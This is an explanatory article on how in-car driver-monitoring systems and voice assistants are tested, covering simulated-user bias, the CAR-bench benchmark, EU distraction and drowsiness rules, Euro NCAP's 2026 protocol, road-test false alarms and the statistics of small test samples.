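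A simulated driver also behaves differently from a person. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks with a text assistant and compared them with 31 language models playing the customer. The models were too cooperative, gave most of their information at the start and rarely objected when the assistant made a mistake. As a result, the assistant succeeded more often with them than with people. If the same holds in cars, an unguided simulated driver makes the assistant look better than it is.

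The error can also go the other way. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as a shopping assistant and changed only the model that played the customer. The assistant's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. On one group of tasks, the assistant succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers and 39% with Americans. On the hardest group, it never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 31% of the time with Americans. Some of that last difference may be chance, because the researchers tried each task only five times with simulated customers, and the success rate on tasks that failed all five times could not go any lower.

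The gap also differed between groups of people. The assistant completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and simulated customers predicted the second group's results less accurately. A driver simulator with only a polite and an impatient personality would not show such differences.

The simulated user may also favour some assistants over others, which is a risk when testers compare language models. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested this by making a simulated user give one assistant better feedback. This changed the assistants' scores and ranks, but none of the three sets of quality checks for simulators detected it. In Negi and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V3 both played the driver and ran one of the six assistants. Repeating some of the conversations with a different model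 as the driver would show whether this affected the comparison.

### Comparing two versions of an assistant

A search adapts its requests to the assistant it is testing, so two versions of an assistant face different tests. If the second version fails less often, it may be better, or the search may have happened to find fewer of its failures. A fixed set of tasks avoids this problem. CAR-bench is one such set for in-car assistants. *Policy as Code* (2026) describes it as having 254 public tasks, 58 functions that the assistant can call and 19 rules it must obey. A language model plays the driver here too. In some tasks, the organisers have removed a function or a piece of information, and the assistant must admit that it cannot help instead of inventing an answer.

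Language models can respond differently to the same request, so CAR-bench repeats each task. *TRACE* (2026) explains that the benchmark measures both the share of tasks the assistant completes every time and the share it completes at least once. If an assistant has an 80% chance of completing each task on any attempt, it will complete about 51% of the tasks in all three attempts and 99% in at least one. The first measure matters more to drivers who use a function every day.

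Car makers could also save the requests that fail in a search and run them on each new version of the assistant, but this can make a new version look better than it is. Suppose an assistant has a 10% chance of failing on each of 1,000 requests. About 100 will fail in the first run. If testers save those 100 and run them again on the unchanged assistant, only about 10 will fail, so failures will seem to have dropped by 90%. To avoid this, testers can repeat each failing request several times before saving it, and run the saved requests on the old version again alongside the new one.

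## Tests on complete cars with people in them

Tests of a network or an assistant alone end with its output. A test of the complete car with a person in the driver's seat also covers the camera's position, the software's speed, the rules that turn gaze estimates into warnings and, in principle, the driver's reaction.

The warning rules alone can determine whether a system with an accurate network works well. Suppose a network reads gaze correctly in 99% of frames, its errors are independent, and the car should warn a driver who looks down for 3.5 seconds, or 105 frames at 30 per second. If the software restarts its timer whenever a frame seems to show the driver looking at the road, only 35% of these looks lead to a warning on time (0.99¹⁰⁵). If it ignores single wrong frames, about 99% do with the same network.

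### What EU law requires

Two EU rules set minimum requirements for new cars. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) covers drowsiness, and its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) covers distraction. A technical service is a test organisation that works for the authority approving the car.

| | Drowsiness | Distraction |
|---|---|---|
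| What the car must detect | Sleepiness at level 8 on a nine-point scale | A long look downwards, such as at the lap |
| Speed | Switches on above 70 km/h, then works from 65 km/h | From 20 km/h |
| Time limit | None in seconds | 6 seconds, or 3.5 seconds from 50 km/h |
| People in the test | At least 10 | At least 1 in the official spot check |
| Who runs the test | The manufacturer; a technical service checks the results and runs one test | A technical service or approval authority; the manufacturer also supplies its own results |
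| All new cars since | July 2024 | July 2026 |

The Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) confirms that the distraction requirement took effect for all new cars and vans on 7 July 2026. In March 2026 a United Nations forum also adopted a distraction regulation based on the EU one, according to the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs.

The drowsiness rule requires the car to check for signs of drowsiness in how the person drives, such as fewer small steering corrections and more large ones, but it does not require a camera that watches the driver. TRL notes that many systems rely mainly on steering, so a car can meet the rule without the face-reading networks that engineers test on images.

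In the manufacturer's trial, participants rate their own sleepiness about every five minutes. Level 8 means "sleepy, some effort to keep awake". A warning counts as correct if the rating before or after it is at least 7. For each person, the manufacturer calculates the share of drowsy episodes that led to a warning, then averages these shares across participants. The average must be above 40% in a simulator and at least 35% on an open road. Alternatively, the manufacturer can meet a lower limit that accounts for variation between people.

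A system that warned four of ten drowsy drivers on the road could therefore pass. With so few people, its true detection rate could be from about 12% to 74%. The pass mark also does not count false alarms. A system that sounded a warning every five minutes, whatever the driver's state, would detect every drowsy episode. The rule requires manufacturers to minimise errors but sets no limit on them.

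The technical service then runs a test that the manufacturer proposed. The car passes as soon as it gives a warning, and the service may repeat a failed attempt twice. The test confirms that the warning works, but provides little evidence of how well it works for different people.

### The spot check for distraction

The annexes to the distraction regulation define the area the system must monitor. It lies more than 30 degrees below the driver's eye level and excludes the windows, a 10-degree margin around them, and anything more than 55 degrees to either side. A phone held up against the windscreen is therefore outside it. The system also need not warn a driver who reads messages in three-second looks, because the rule covers only single long looks.

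The test driver looks at up to 14 places, including both knees, the lap, the gear shifter and the central screen, once at 20 to 35 km/h and once at 50 to 65 km/h. The system has an extra half second to allow for measurement error. If no warning comes, the driver repeats the test with a different action, such as reaching for something instead of reading. The car fails only if it also misses both repeats at the same place and speed.

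The 14 places and two speeds give 28 measurements. A system that missed one look in five at random would have a 0.8% chance of missing any given look three times in a row, so it would pass the whole test about 80% of the time. Errors that always occur at the same place would be much easier to catch.

The test driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair, unless the manufacturer allows them. The manufacturer must separately show that the system works for a representative part of the driving population, but the rule sets no minimum number of people for this. The Commission chose requirements that it considered attainable with immature technology. By July 2027 it plans stricter ones that cover repeated short glances away from the road and drivers who are looking at the road but not paying attention.

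### Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol

Euro NCAP, an independent organisation that gives new cars safety ratings of up to five stars, tests far more than the law requires. In 2026 it raised the points available for driver monitoring from 2 to 25, according to Auto Express, a British car magazine. Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) divides the 25 points as follows. The last column adds up the points a car can earn for warnings alone.

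| Driver's state | What the car must recognise | Points | For warnings alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away lasting 3 to 4 seconds | 5 | 1.5 |
| Short distraction | Looks away that add up to 10 seconds within 30 seconds | 5 | 1.5 |
| Phone use | Repeated looks at a phone | 5 | 2.5 |
| Impairment | Drowsiness, or the effects of alcohol or drugs | 4 | 1 |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds | 2 | 0.5 |
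| Sleep | Eyes closed for at least 3 seconds | 2 | 0.5 |
| Unresponsive driver | No look back at the road within 3 seconds of a warning, or eyes closed for at least 6 seconds | 2 | 0 |

A car that only warns can earn at most 7.5 of the 25 points. The rest depend on what the car does with its estimate of the driver's state. For example, its collision warning or automatic brakes must react at least 0.2 seconds earlier when the driver is distracted. At 80 km/h, the car travels 4.4 metres in that time. For an unresponsive driver, the car must stop safely or slow to less than 10 km/h.

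The protocol separates "owl" movements, in which the driver turns the head, from "lizard" movements, in which the driver mainly moves the eyes. A system that tracks only the head would miss a driver who faces the road while reading a phone on one knee. A car earns the long-distraction points for a type of movement only if it covers every location listed for that type. For example, a system that recognises owl movements towards the side window but not the footwell earns no long-distraction points for owl movements.

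Manufacturers must show that the system works for drivers aged 16 to 80, from very small women to very large men, with all six Fitzpatrick skin types and eye openings of 6 to 12 millimetres. It must work in bright daylight and near darkness, and with face masks, short or long beards and lightly tinted glasses. The system may fail if the driver has dark sunglasses, a hat, thick eyelash make-up or a fringe over the eyes, but the car must then tell the driver within ten seconds. Euro NCAP measures how dark the lenses are at the wavelength the camera uses, which is usually near-infrared.

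Euro NCAP's laboratories check a sample of these claims. Under the *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), Euro NCAP randomly selects at least half of the claimed places for non-driving distractions, and the test driver wears a randomly chosen cap, brimless hat, pair of dark sunglasses or face mask. If the camera sits in the instrument cluster, the driver also grips the top of the steering wheel for ten seconds to block its view. Random selection makes it harder to design a system just to pass the test. But the procedure sets no minimum number of test drivers, so the evidence on how well a system works for different faces comes mostly from the manufacturer.

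These tests also don't show whether a warning helps a distracted person. The test driver knows the warning is coming and has been told to look back at the road when it sounds. Measuring how people react would require drivers who are really distracted and don't expect the warning.

The protocol's other five points concern the car's controls, including speech. For tasks such as calling a contact or navigating to an address, the car must accept a voice command, have a dedicated button for it and offer another way to do the same thing.

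### The first two cars

Euro NCAP published its first results under the new protocol in July 2026. The BMW iX3 scored 73% in the Safe Driving category and the Chinese-made Zeekr 7GT scored 79%. Both received five stars. According to The Brake Report, the iX3's monitoring was effective at detecting fatigue and impairment but less sensitive to brief distraction. ANCAP, Euro NCAP's Australasian counterpart, also found it weaker at detecting distraction. However, Euro NCAP's own summary, *BMW iX3* (2026), describes the scores for both kinds of detection as good.

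The Zeekr earned maximum marks for acute visual distraction and for fatigue and drowsiness, according to Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety*. The six-point gap between the cars is a poor measure of the difference in monitoring, because the Safe Driving score also covers seat belts, speed-limit recognition and controls. The Zeekr lost marks for relying on its touchscreen, as The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026* reports, so its lead in monitoring may be larger than that gap.

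### False alarms on the road

In November 2026 Auto Express published a comparison of seven cars by Gibson (2026), *Car ADAS megatest*. The testers drove a route of about 60 kilometres through towns, countryside and motorways. BMWBlog's *The BMW iX3 Beat Tesla And Volvo In A Seven-Car Driver Assistance Test* (2026) gives the scores:

| Car | Speed assistance and driver monitoring (of 21) | Assisted driving (of 20) |
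|---|---|---|
| BMW iX3 | 21 | 18 |
| Volvo EX60 | 20 | 15 |
| Ford Puma Gen-E | 16 | 15 |
| Volkswagen T-Roc | 15 | 16 |
| Tesla Model Y | 12 | 16 |
| Jaecoo 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Leapmotor B10 | 2 | 6 |

A pair of glasses fooled the T-Roc's monitoring. The Jaecoo gave false distraction alerts. The Leapmotor has a five-star Euro NCAP rating, but its systems were so poor that the testers switched them off. Jaecoo and Leapmotor both responded with software updates; Jaecoo's is due from early 2027.

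The iX3's perfect score does not contradict Euro NCAP's finding about brief distraction. A system that reacts slowly to short looks away will also give fewer unnecessary warnings, which helps its score on a drive with mostly attentive testers. Such a drive can expose false alarms but reveals few missed distractions. The first score also combines monitoring with speed-limit recognition, so it cannot be used to rank the monitoring systems alone.

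Other sources report similar complaints. In *Overbearing safety tech is annoying, but BMW and Polestar have nailed it*, Barker, the editor of Auto Express, describes covering the camera of a BYD Seal 6 to stop its warnings. Dagens PS's *För mycket "pling och plong" i nya bilar* reports a survey of 4,553 German drivers by the firm Uscale. In it, 43% said they had received attention warnings they could not explain, though this is apparently a share of dissatisfied users, not of all drivers. More than eight in ten drivers were satisfied with driver assistance overall.

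Euro NCAP's strategy chief, Matthew Avery, told Auto Express that the organisation wants to get rid of unnecessary sounds. According to Dagens PS, Euro NCAP is collecting data on false warnings in 2026 and aims to include performance in real traffic in its ratings from 2029. Its laboratories already note false monitoring alerts on public roads, and the organisation can withhold points for a feature if drivers are likely to find it unacceptable.

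Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) suggests false-alert rates that manufacturers might report, though none is a pass mark. The rate is 0.05 an hour, or one every 20 hours, for each of long distraction, short distraction and phone use. For impairment, it is one every two hours, or one every second day for a person who drives an hour a day.

The Jaecoo gave six distraction warnings on the route, some while the driver was assessing the traffic, according to *Эксперты испытали системы безопасности семи автомобилей на дорогах* on the Russian site Tvoe-avto. If the drive took two hours and half of the warnings were false, the rate of false warnings would be 1.5 an hour, ten times the suggested total for the three kinds of distraction.

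Confirming that false alarms are very rare takes far more driving. For the function that stops the car when the driver seems unresponsive, the guidance suggests a rate of one false alarm in 1,000 hours, and 30 to 100 hours of recorded driving by day and the same by night. Even 200 hours without a false alarm would show only that the rate is below about 0.015 an hour, which is 15 times the suggested rate. Confirming the suggested rate would take about 3,000 hours without a false alarm. As few as three people could fill the list of drivers for these recordings, although false alarms may depend on the shape of a driver's eyes.

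### What ten drivers can show

If a car detects distraction in all ten drivers tested, its miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 5%, testers would need 59 drivers without a miss, and to show that it is below 1%, they would need 299. Repeating the test with the same ten people would add little if misses depend on the driver's face.

Recordings can make up for having too few people in tests of the complete car. Suppose a manufacturer films 300 people in the production car, and the network reads each person's gaze well enough for a warning. The network's miss rate is then below 1% with 95% confidence. If engineers also feed 3,000 independent gaze sequences into the warning software and it responds correctly to all of them, its miss rate is below 0.1%, also with 95% confidence. A driver goes without a warning only if the network or the warning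 software fails, so the combined miss rate is below 1.1%. The confidence in this total is at least 90%, because each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong.

The calculation requires the production camera in its final position, since every network in Florez-Zela's eye-state benchmark did worse on images from another source. It also leaves out problems that occur in neither test, such as a delay when the car's computer is busy. Testing the complete car with ten drivers can help find these. If the true miss rate were 1.1%, two or more of the ten drivers would have a miss in only about one in 200 such trials. Although ten successes would prove little, two or more misses would be strong evidence of a problem that the separate tests did not reveal.

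Two international standards provide a framework for combining such evidence. ISO 21448, which replaced ISO/PAS 21448 in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a fault, for example when a shadow makes a working network misread an eye. Manufacturers must deal with known unsafe situations, search for unknown ones, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. Manufacturers who follow it derive the network's requirements from the vehicle's safety requirements, and support their safety case with evidence about the data, the network and its use in the car. For a distraction warning, they would derive a limit on gaze errors from the limit on missed warnings, and the limit on gaze errors would determine how many people the test recordings need.

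Euro NCAP's dossier comes close to this combination. Manufacturers report how often the system detects scripted behaviour in recordings of about ten people, with suggested rates of 80% for most long distractions, 60% for phone use and 40% for drowsiness. The laboratory then checks some of the same behaviour in the car. However, these rates only count alerts, so when a car gives no warning after the driver looks at the footwell, they do not show whether the network misread the eyes or the warning software reset its timer. Manufacturers could find the cause of each missed warning by recording the network's gaze estimates during the laboratory tests and comparing them with the video of the driver.
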